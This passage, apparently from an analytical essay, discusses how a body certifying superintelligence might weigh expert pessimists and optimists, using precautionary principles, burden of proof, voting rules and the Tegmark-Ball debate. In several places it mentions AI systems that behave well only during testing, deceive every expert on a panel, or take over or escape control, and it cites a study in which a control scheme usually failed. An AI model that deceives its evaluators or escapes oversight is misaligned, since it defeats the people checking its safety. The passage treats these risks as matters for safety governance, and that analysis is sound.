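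The count of four false alarms in 88 cases is less favourable to pessimists than it looks, because Hansen and Tickner required strong evidence of harmlessness before calling a case a false alarm. Such evidence is hard to get. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If all the uncertain cases eventually proved harmless, false alarms would slightly outnumber real risks.

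The study also excluded warnings that regulators had rightly ignored. One was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. Because no government had restricted the vaccine, the case didn't count as a regulatory false alarm, but it should count in an assessment of how reliable warnings are.

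The way the sample was selected probably also makes warnings look less reliable than they are. Many of the 88 cases came from a few books and websites by critics of regulation, who had an incentive to choose the weakest warnings. If a third of even those proved to be real risks, the share among all warnings might well be higher.

The comparison with missed dangers has a similar problem. The case studies in the first volume of the agency's report were all dangers that regulators had failed to act on, because the editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Neither collection is a random sample of warnings or reassurances. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require the share of dangerous products that drew warnings and the share of harmless ones that did, and Hansen and Tickner's study provides neither. The study is good evidence that critics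 often call warnings false alarms too readily, but a certifying body can't use it to decide how much to trust a pessimist about superintelligence.

### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, while the other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with its own drives towards self-preservation and control. The groups had more in common than their public arguments suggest, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

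The less worried respondents tended to know less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on.

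This seems to be only a limited reason to give optimists less belief weight. An expert who has never considered an argument can't provide much evidence against it, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about safety, in which case the worry would explain the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so familiarity with that idea would account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. And the most worried respondents knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning, which is a reason to question their judgment on other points.

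Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on their opinions. If ignorance were the main cause of optimism, the warnings might have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

The sample is small and may be unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Even the newest answers are nearly two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

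Experts' reasons matter more to a certifying body than how many take each side. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. That reason for optimism would be irrelevant once a developer had applied to certify a superintelligence. The belief that AI systems are tools without goals of their own would still matter, but experts could test it on the system being certified. The body would need to give every expert the same evidence and the strongest arguments from both sides before asking for an estimate.

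## Precautionary principles and the burden of proof

The record of past warnings is too patchy to show that pessimists are generally more reliable than optimists. The philosopher Hans Jonas nevertheless argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) that predictions of doom about a powerful technology deserve more weight than predictions of bliss. Scholars generally credit the book with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term.

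If Jonas was right, a certifying body could favour the pessimists on its panel without showing that they know more than their colleagues. But Jonas's word "heed" could mean believing the pessimists, or acting cautiously whether or not the body believes them.

### Why Jonas put doom first

*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes Jonas's two reasons for his rule: modern technology puts an enormous amount at stake, and nobody can predict its effects well enough. The rule needs both reasons, because people could gamble and learn from their mistakes if the stakes were small, and they could act on the best forecast if forecasts were good.

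In a German passage that the University of Vienna reproduces, Jonas writes that ethics must respond to uncertainty itself with a new principle. He says people should give prophecies of doom *mehr Gehör* (more of a hearing), a phrase that does not imply believing them.

Jonas bases the rule on an axiom that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". He worried about technologies that would distort human life as well as ones that would end it, so the axiom would probably cover both extinction and a permanent loss of human control.

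The axiom also limits the rule to gambles with everything, so it gives no reason to heed pessimists more about a chatbot's bad medical advice. Jonas held that the hope of improving life through technology doesn't justify so large a stake, which rules out the argument that the benefits of a safe superintelligence justify the gamble. An optimist could still argue that refusing superintelligence endangers humanity too.

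Jonas also called forecasts of doom illustrations rather than proofs. He thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss, and that a forecast only has to describe something possible to help them do this. A pessimist's account of how a superintelligence might disempower humanity could show a certifying body what it has to protect, even if the account is unlikely to come true.

He said it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because people prophesy doom "to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). That is fair to a pessimist who persuaded people to act, but it makes pessimists hard to check. If a body refuses a system because of a warning, nobody may ever find out whether the system was dangerous, whereas people will probably discover a mistaken reassurance once someone relies on it.

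According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea of giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety goes back to Jonas. In 2002 John Harris and Søren Holm objected that this systematically discounts evidence pointing in one direction and would distort people's beliefs in the long run. Defenders reply that regulators, unlike scientists, aim mainly to prevent harm. Peterson offered precaution as a guide to regulators' beliefs for the same reason. But a regulator with distorted beliefs can choose the more dangerous option, as the inflated estimates of chemical risks showed. The objection doesn't apply to Jonas if his forecasts only illustrate what is at stake.

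Even so, a certifying body couldn't adopt Jonas's rule as it stands. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that for Jonas the possibility of the worst is enough, however improbable, and that he thought the uncertainty would never go away. The precautionary principle in law, by contrast, calls for provisional measures, which regulators adjust as they learn more. A body that followed Jonas to the letter would have no reason to consult experts, because no test can make a catastrophe impossible and it would therefore refuse every superintelligence forever.

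### Weak and strong principles

Governments agreed on a much milder principle at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under the Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest principles forbid an activity until somebody has shown it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence is one of these, since it would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely.

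If the Rio principle were applied to certification, optimists could no longer object to a refusal to certify merely because nobody has proved the system dangerous. They could still argue that the danger is tiny or that the refusal isn't cost-effective. The principle takes no comparable argument away from pessimists, so it treats the two kinds of dissent unequally, though only slightly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such weak principles trivial, because he thought everyone already accepts that action doesn't require absolute proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is doubtful, since people have often used the lack of proof as an argument against regulating. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that even a weak principle rules out some ways of making decisions, such as relying only on cost-benefit analysis, which requires probabilities and so could never justify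 acting on a danger that nobody can quantify. A certifying body that applied the Rio principle could refuse to certify a system before anyone had worked out a reliable failure rate.

Most defenders of strong precautionary principles ask only that the developer prove safety to a set standard. Critics often assume that these principles demand proof of absolute safety, which would halt all progress. Requiring a set standard instead makes strong precaution workable, but its effect then depends on the standard.

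### When to reason from the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when people should base decisions on the worst case. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another is worth 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. A person following maximin would choose the first because 6 is more than 5. But if good conditions are 99% likely, the first option has an expected value of 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

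Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would therefore use maximin only when four conditions hold. One is that people don't reliably know how likely the outcomes are. This describes superintelligence fairly well at present, since well-known experts give probabilities of catastrophe that differ several thousandfold. Years of testing might change that for a particular system, and the certifying body could then go back to comparing its estimate with a threshold.

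People must also care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Someone who wants superintelligence mainly for the extra wealth might meet this condition, because Jones's models suggest that more wealth adds little once people are well off, but someone who hopes to live 1,400 years instead of 40 does not. The condition is easier to meet for a delay than for a permanent ban, since most of the gains would still be available later.

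Using maximin also requires that the rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes and that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable one. Extinction is unacceptable on almost any view, but refusing to certify may not prevent it. If a rival could launch an equally dangerous system anyway, extinction is the worst outcome of both certifying and refusing, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The worst-case argument therefore supports an enforceable international prohibition much more strongly than a refusal by one country.

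The last condition is that the threat be realistic. David Resnik, who has defended his own precautionary principle, distinguishes plausible threats from probable ones. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close analogy or a coherent explanation of how it would happen, even if people think it very unlikely. The danger from superintelligence probably meets this standard, although some optimists deny that anyone has convincingly explained how an AI system would cause extinction.

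Gardiner thought that disputes over climate policy were mostly about whether his conditions held, and that few people disagreed about the principle. For superintelligence, the conditions about gains and an acceptable alternative are the most doubtful. Optimists can reject worst-case reasoning on either ground without claiming the danger is small.

The choice of rule matters too. *Minimax regret* also ignores probabilities, but it selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what people get and the best they could have got. Bostrom's figures for people now alive show how much the two rules' recommendations can differ.

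| | Years if the system is safe | Years if it is unsafe | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Refuse permanently | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

The body would refuse to certify the system under maximin but would certify it under minimax regret. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommended minimax regret as a precautionary rule in 1993, partly because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replied that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, which favours maximin. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the verdict would be the same whether the two pessimists on the panel of nine put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 2%. Their dissent would matter only if it changed which outcomes the body considered realistic, or how bad it considered them.

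### Steel's tests for a precaution

Steel wanted a principle for choosing which precautions to take. In his 2014 account, a precaution must be proportional, which means it must be both consistent and efficient. It is *consistent* if the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it, and *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Whether a refusal is consistent depends on how much evidence the body requires before treating something as a threat. If it acts against any catastrophe that somebody can imagine, it should refuse to certify a superintelligence. But somebody can also imagine that enforcing the refusal would start a nuclear war, so by the same principle it should not refuse. If the body acts only on threats with a credible scientific basis, the war might no longer count, and the refusal could stand. Steel advises setting a safety target first and then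 using the weakest evidence requirement that avoids such contradictions.

This doesn't always give pessimists the answer they want. If there were credible evidence that enforcement would lead to war, a stricter requirement wouldn't remove the problem, and the body would have to find a different precaution.

Optimists can use the efficiency test by showing that outside monitoring would meet the safety target as well as a refusal would, or that a refusal with a yearly review would do as well as a permanent ban. The body should then choose the less burdensome option. But optimists can't use the test to trade some safety for larger benefits once the target is fixed. They have to make that argument when the body sets the target.

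The economist Alan Randall, whose 2011 book sets out a similar principle, adds that precautions should produce evidence as well as protection. The more people are likely to learn about the threat from a precaution, the less evidence of danger they should need before adopting it. On this view, refusing to certify a system for six months requires less evidence of danger if the developer spends that time testing it than if nobody learns anything new.

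Steel also argues for precaution from history. He thinks regulators have repeatedly acted too late when an influential group stood to gain quickly and the harm was uncertain or distant, and that people should look for ways to correct systematic errors when they find them. A developer with a finished superintelligence would be about as influential as an applicant can be. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help a certifying body resist pressure from the developer, but such pressure doesn't show that an independent optimist on the panel is wrong.

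### Protecting the public before producers

The philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette made a moral argument for the same burden in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). Wrongly prohibiting a technology mostly hurts its producers, while wrongly permitting it mostly hurts the public. She argued that protecting the public should come first because producers get most of the benefits, know more about the technology, and have more money to defend their interests. She also held that protecting people from harm matters more than giving them extra benefits.

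Much of this applies to superintelligence. A developer would know far more about its system than the people living with the danger, and most of those people would have had no say in building it. A company also couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction.

The argument is weaker where the public would also lose from a refusal, as patients would if a safe superintelligence could cure them. It would then depend mostly on Shrader-Frechette's priority for preventing harm. The philosopher Stephen John has defended a similar priority for governments. He considers their duty not to harm their citizens stronger than their duty to benefit them. Someone who accepts this priority will treat a death that the body causes by certifying a system as worse than a death from a disease the system might have cured.

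That is a reason for a stricter threshold or a heavier burden of proof on the developer, but it is not evidence of which experts are right about the system.

### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

A strong precautionary principle, as Sunstein describes it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His best-known objection, from 2005, is that regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids every option, including the precautions it recommends.

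A simple rule that Peterson formulated in 2003 can exclude every option. It requires decision makers to reject any option with a nonzero probability of an outcome below some minimum. Certifying a superintelligence might lead to extinction, so the certifying body must reject that option. But refusing might leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that a safe superintelligence would have prevented, so the body must reject refusal too.

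Randall replied that Sunstein had attacked a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the risks of acting and not acting are usually unequal. In the environmental cases that inspired the principle, the harm from leaving a dangerous substance unregulated was often much greater than the harm from restricting a safe one.

This reply rebuts the claim that precaution always leads to paralysis, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, where optimists and pessimists both describe catastrophes. A pessimist can't assume that a ban would carry only minor dangers just because bans on asbestos or pesticides usually did. Someone has to compare the danger of launching with the dangers of refusing, including tyranny, a reckless rival and the chance that a temporary refusal becomes permanent. If refusal turns out to be much less dangerous, precaution supports it.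 Sunstein doesn't oppose all precaution, and has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), which offers a formal proof that precaution conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. His basic version of the principle is that people should prefer the act less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, if the fatal outcomes are equally bad.

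The precautionary rule conflicts mainly with what decision theorists call an Archimedean condition, under which a large enough change in one kind of outcome can always make up for a change in another. Suppose a body compares two versions of a system. One is very useful and has a 2% chance of causing extinction. The other is less useful but a little safer. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the danger must exactly make up for the lost usefulness, so that the body is indifferent between the two versions. Suppose this happens when the safer version's risk is 1.9%. The precautionary rule still requires the body to prefer the safer version, so the body can't satisfy both the rule and the condition.

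Thomas Boyer-Kassem, a philosopher of science, rejected three of the proof's premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). He argued that its treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, because Peterson's rule requires people to know which act is more likely to be fatal, and they often turn to precaution when they don't know that. He also questioned the Archimedean condition, because some harms may not be comparable with ordinary benefits. Finally, he thought Peterson's formula was a poor rendering of the precautionary principle. He conjectured, but didn't prove, that a better version could be coherent. Randall had made a related complaint, that Peterson assumed the ideal conditions for ordinary risk management and then found that a principle meant for other conditions did badly under them.

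For a certifying body, the Archimedean condition is the one worth arguing about. A pessimist who says that no benefit could make up for a higher risk of extinction rejects this condition and so escapes the proof. That position is awkward, because it would require giving up a cure for cancer to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. A body that uses a threshold has already agreed to trade danger against benefits. It accepts the Archimedean condition and rejects Peterson's absolute rule, so the proof doesn't count against it.

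### Who has to prove what, and how well

Putting the burden of proof on the developer doesn't settle how much proof is enough. If a certifying body can express everything it knows as a single probability, it makes no difference who carries the burden. The same systems pass whether the developer must show that a system is at least 99% likely to be safe or objectors must show that it is more than 1% likely to be unsafe.

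The burden of proof matters when the evidence is too weak to support a single estimate of the risk. For example, the threshold might be 1%, and the certifying body might be able only to narrow the risk to a range.

| Danger according to the evidence | Burden on the developer | Burden on the objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1% and 0.5% | Certify | Certify |
| Between 0.2% and 6% | Refuse | Certify |
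| Between 3% and 15% | Refuse | Refuse |

The burden of proof decides the outcome only when neither side can show whether the risk is above or below 1%. Such cases might be rare for a new aspirin but could be the usual result for the first superintelligence, so the choice of who carries the burden could decide most applications for certification.

The standard of proof determines how often the outcome depends on who carries the burden. Suppose the certifying body is 80% confident that the danger is below 1%. A developer who carries the burden wins if the standard is 75% confidence and loses if it is 95%. If the objectors carry it, they must show that the danger is above 1%. The body is only 20% confident of that, so they lose under both standards.

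In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, argued that lawmakers should decide how strong evidence must be by looking at how that standard affects people's behaviour before they reach court. Allowing courts to punish on weaker evidence will deter more harmful acts, but also discourage more harmless ones that might look harmful.

Certification would have similar effects on developers. Suppose that under a lax rule, developers submit 80 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, and that a test passes 90% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of the 74 that pass, two are unsafe, or 2.7%. If the certifying body also required an expensive outside investigation, and 15 of the 20 developers with unsafe systems decided not to apply, only 0.7% of the systems that passed the same test would be unsafe. If the investigation instead deterred mainly small companies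 with safe systems, that percentage would rise. A certifying body therefore has to consider which developers each standard would deter.

Who carries the burden of proof also affects how companies behave. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri pointed out that a company has a reason not to study its product's dangers if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. Under the opposite rule, the company needs the studies to show that the product is safe. Arcuri suggested that the two sides share the burden, with opponents producing at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and the company supplying certain information before approval. For superintelligence, this would stop a pessimist from defeating an application with a bare assertion, but the developer, who has the system and the test logs, would still have to supply most of the evidence.

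A certifying body could avoid some of these difficulties by averaging over the range of plausible dangers, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals. This would give it a single figure to compare with the threshold. But someone would still need to produce the evidence behind the range, and the developer can usually do that most cheaply.

### The Tegmark-Ball debate

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball argued over who should have to prove what in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate that Liron Shapira hosted in late 2025 and published with a transcript. Tegmark defended the Statement on Superintelligence but spent much of the time on a more detailed proposal, modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. A developer would have to quantify its system's harms and benefits and persuade independent experts with no financial stake that the harms were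 small enough.

Tegmark thought that such a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as an AI system that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrows the government. As an example, he cited the law on nuclear reactors, which he said requires builders to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Companies could choose how to meet the requirement, and a company that couldn't yet make its case could return when it was able to.

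Ball answered that regulators don't generally ask anyone to prove a negative. Nobody could prove that an aeroplane won't crash. Aviation regulators ask for positive statements about its parts, such as that the material in a turbine meets a particular technical standard. Tegmark agreed with this description, but said the government ultimately wants to know something like the average number of flight hours before a failure.

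They were closer on this point than they sounded, since a certificate, like the reactor figure, would only put an upper limit on the danger. Ball's harder question was what the positive statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Engineers can study how turbine blades fail by testing many of them. A developer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even a perfect record would mean little if the system behaved well only during testing.

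Ball also objected that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If a ban allowed only one approved group to do this, the group would have a monopoly, which he considered dangerous in itself. Tegmark's licensing proposal partly avoids the objection if the developer can build enough of the system to test it before needing approval.

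Ball then argued that a licensing regime has to justify itself as well. He thought every top-down regulatory system carries "a high burden of proof", because it locks in its designers' assumptions. The FDA, for example, tests drugs on large populations because its founders assumed that a disease works the same way in everyone. He said this approach suits personalised treatments badly. In AI, he expected licensing to attract industries that wanted protection from competition, and to make tyranny by a small ruling class more likely. He didn't say the burden was impossible to meet, and he was open to asking companies for some guarantees based on tests of their models.

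Tegmark and Ball each put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to change the existing situation, but they had different changes in mind. Tegmark meant the arrival of a superintelligence, which its developer would have to justify, while Ball meant a new regulator with power over a general-purpose technology, which its proponents would have to justify. Both could be right, since a legislature might demand strong evidence before it created a certifying body, and that body might then demand strong evidence from developers. But the side effects of licensing, such as the FDA's failings, are relevant only to the legislature's decision, because they are not evidence about whether a particular system is safe.

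Ball preferred to let a technology spread, leave the courts to deal with the harm it causes, and write standards from experience. Tegmark agreed that this approach had worked for cars, but rejected it for technologies where even one mistake would be too many. When he asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct, Ball conceded that liability law handles such extreme risks badly. Ball's case against licensing superintelligence therefore depends either on his belief that extinction is very unlikely or on licensing being both harmful and ineffective.

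Shapira asked both of them how likely a catastrophe was if governments added little or no further regulation. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there was still nothing like an FDA for AI. The two figures describe slightly different events, since people could lose control of AI and survive, but the odds differ by a factor of about 90,000. Someone who started from Ball's figure would need extraordinarily strong evidence to reach Tegmark's.

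Neither gave evidence of that strength. Tegmark said that in a paper he wrote with three students, a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That is a reason to distrust the scheme, but others might work better. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known what it would do.

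If Tegmark and Ball both sat on a certifying body that put the burden of proof on the developer, the body would refuse certification when it couldn't tell, after hearing them both, whether the danger was below the threshold. The rule would not make Tegmark's 90% more credible or Ball's 0.01% less credible.

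## The objection that the condition gives pessimists a veto

A developer who carries the burden of proof can still win, because the certifying body may decide that its evidence outweighs a pessimist's warnings. Critics of the Statement on Superintelligence suspect that no developer could ever win under its consensus condition. Their charge has four steps:

1. In any large group of experts, some will object to every superintelligent system.
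2. Only the pessimists' objections block anything. They prevent a consensus and so keep the prohibition in place, whereas optimists' objections do nothing to lift it.
3. Developers can therefore never meet the condition.
4. A prohibition with a condition that nobody can meet is a permanent ban.

The second step describes the Statement fairly. The third follows only if a handful of objections is enough to prevent a "broad" consensus, so much of the dispute is about how many objections that takes.

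The signatories disagree about whether they signed a ban. Russell denied that it was one, but another signatory, writing for the South African technology site Stuff, described the Statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Dean Ball. He was surprised when Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "never".

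### How many objections a panel can absorb

Suppose 20 experts assess each system, and each wrongly objects to a safe system 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 approve a safe system is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A unanimity rule would therefore refuse nearly two thirds of safe systems, even if no expert is stubborn or careless.

Suppose also that each expert spots an unsafe system 60% of the time. The table shows what happens as the panel tolerates more objections.

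| Objections allowed | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.01 |
| One | 74% | 0.3 |
| Two | 92% | 5 |
| Four | 99.7% | 320 |

Allowing two objections removes most of the wrongful prohibitions and still lets through only about five in a million unsafe systems. This works because an unsafe system draws 12 objections on average and a safe one draws one.

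Unanimity gets harder as the panel grows. A panel of 100 such experts would unanimously approve a safe system only 0.6% of the time. Allowing up to two objections would raise that to 12%, and allowing objections from up to one expert in ten would raise it to 99%. The objection that pessimists get a veto is therefore strongest against a rule that tolerates a fixed number of objections from a large field. A "broad scientific consensus" among thousands of researchers only makes sense if it is defined as a percentage.

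### Blind spots that experts share

The figure of five in a million depends on each expert having an independent chance of noticing the danger. But real experts may have learned the same methods and read the same test report, and a system that can deceive one of them can probably deceive the rest.

Suppose 1% of unsafe systems have a flaw that none of the 20 experts would notice, so the panel treats these systems exactly like safe ones. If the panel allows two objections, it then certifies about 0.9% of all unsafe systems, roughly 1,800 times as many as before.

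Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem, because it greatly reduces the number of certificates without making each one more trustworthy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 systems are unsafe, and ten of those have the hidden flaw. A panel that allows two objections certifies about nine of the ten, along with 8,321 safe systems. A panel that requires unanimity certifies about four of the ten, along with 3,226 safe systems. In both cases, about one certified system in 900 is unsafe.

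Shared mistakes also weaken the veto objection. If all 20 experts always reached the same verdict, they would approve 95% of safe systems, but also 40% of unsafe ones. A real panel would fall somewhere between this and full independence, so accidental vetoes would be rarer, and approval less reassuring, than the figures of 36% and five in a million suggest.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* illustrates the problem using the example of a religion whose followers make up 90% of a population and take their opinions on some topic from one guru. Counting each follower separately would treat the guru's opinion as that of a large majority. Similarly, 18 approvals that all rely on the developer's own safety report may be little better evidence of safety than one.

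### Experts who vote against their own evidence

In 1998, the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer found another problem with unanimity, which arises even when experts make independent mistakes. They modelled juries that can convict only if every juror votes guilty. Under this rule, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with private doubts might therefore reason that, if the vote matters, the other jurors have all seen enough to convict, and the doubts are probably mistaken. When several jurors reason like this, they can convict a defendant whom each of them privately thought innocent.

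*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this result the "Jury Paradox". People who think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty will want to make conviction harder, yet requiring more votes can make wrongful convictions more likely. When the verdict must be unanimous, the probability of a wrongful conviction never falls to zero, however large the jury.

A panel that must approve a system unanimously has the same structure, with certification in place of conviction. Take the same 20 experts, and suppose that one system in ten is unsafe and that every expert accepts a 1% threshold. One expert notices a sign of danger that is 12 times as likely to appear in an unsafe system as in a safe one. But this expert's objection matters only if the other 19 approve, and 19 honest approvals are about 14 million times as likely for a safe system. Given both the sign and the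 approvals, the expert should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in ten million, and approve it.

If everyone did this, approvals would carry no information and the sign of danger would matter again. In the model, experts who notice a danger therefore end up objecting only some of the time, about 40% with these numbers.

| Rule | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified, per million |
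|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 36% | 0.01 |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 67% | 3,900 |
| Four objections allowed, honest votes | 99.7% | 320 |

When experts vote strategically, a unanimity rule certifies unsafe systems about 12 times as often as a rule that allows four objections, and it still refuses a third of the safe ones. Experts have no reason to vote strategically under the four-objection rule, because four objections put the probability of danger at about 0.2%, below the threshold, and a fifth raises it to 6%. An expert who might cast the fifth objection therefore does best to report what they saw.

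Some experimental evidence supports the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people faced a decision like a jury's. When conviction had to be unanimous, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence.

But an expert panel may behave differently. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to juries whose members can communicate and whose trials can end without a verdict. Experts who talk before voting can ask their colleagues what they noticed, so they have less need to infer it from how those colleagues would vote. The strategic argument also depends on all the experts accepting the same threshold. An expert who insisted on a danger below one in a hundred million, as Bostrom's 2003 argument about future generations implies, would still object. A veto might therefore lead moderate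 pessimists to stop objecting while the most extreme ones could still block every certification.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can act for the whole group. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes random errors in estimating the action's value. A harmful action will be taken if just one person overestimates its value enough to act. In their model, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, the chance that somebody acts reaches about 50% with only four people.

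The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one person can *spoil* something good. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused to weep, so he was not released. If 20 experts each had a veto over a system with a true value of +1, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would veto it.

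Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The Soviet Union used its veto in the early years to keep new members out, and the United States has used it more recently to protect Israel from criticism. Some of these vetoes presumably served national interests, but governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. If an international body certified superintelligence under the same rule, both self-interest and honest error could lead members to veto.

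This is good support for the objection to a literal veto, but the curse applies to launching too. Suppose five developers could each launch a system with a true value of −1, and each relied on its own judgment. There would be a 58% chance that at least one of them launched it. Without any rule, the most optimistic developer decides, just as the most pessimistic expert decides under a veto. Leaving the decision to the most optimistic developer is the worse problem if the launch is irreversible.

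Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can spoil a plan should first imagine that they are the most pessimistic member of the group and that everyone else approves. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors reason this way, and it could suppress a correct warning if the others have all missed the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest keeping one's own opinion but letting the group decide, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". An expert can then honestly report a 20% chance of danger without being able to block the certificate.

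In simulations, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. It is less suitable when experts report only whether they think a system is safe, because it then doesn't account for the difference in harm between certifying an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one. It also corrects for experts' biases only to the extent that those biases differ.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied their peers have sometimes done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. An engineer who discovers that a developer is hiding a dangerous test result could be in a similar position. A rule that keeps lone pessimists from blocking a certificate shouldn't discourage them from speaking out.

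### Ball's two panels

How easily a panel blocks a system also depends on who sits on it and what they have to decide. In Shapira's debate, Ball imagined a law that made nine people, such as the Supreme Court's justices, vote publicly on whether each leading AI model was likely to take over the world. He would have opposed such a law for other reasons, but the verdicts wouldn't have worried him, because he predicted that all nine would vote no on a future model such as GPT-7.

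He then imagined a panel of union representatives and other interest groups that had to consider whether the model would be good for the economy and whether it might eliminate jobs or be dangerous. He thought this panel might block a model that was very good for society because it would displace workers.

Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said people had signed the Statement for many reasons. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, was mainly worried about losing control of AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

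Ball offered no evidence from real panels, and he could be confident about the vote on the narrow question only because he considers a takeover very unlikely. Nine experts who shared Tegmark's view would vote very differently on a superintelligence. Still, Ball's prediction of a 0–9 vote implies that he doesn't expect every expert panel to include someone who objects automatically. He was more worried about panels with too broad a remit.

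The Statement contains both kinds of test. Scientific consensus on safety and control is fairly close to Ball's narrow vote. "Strong public buy-in" is much closer to his panel of interest groups, since people can withhold support for any reason, including jobs or religion. If the public still objected, the prohibition would stay in place even if scientists unanimously found superintelligence safe, but the public would hold that veto, not pessimistic experts. The two conditions may also be easier to meet together than they seem. In the US poll that Hardin reported, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, so a scientific consensus might win over many of them.

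### Gene editing and modified crops

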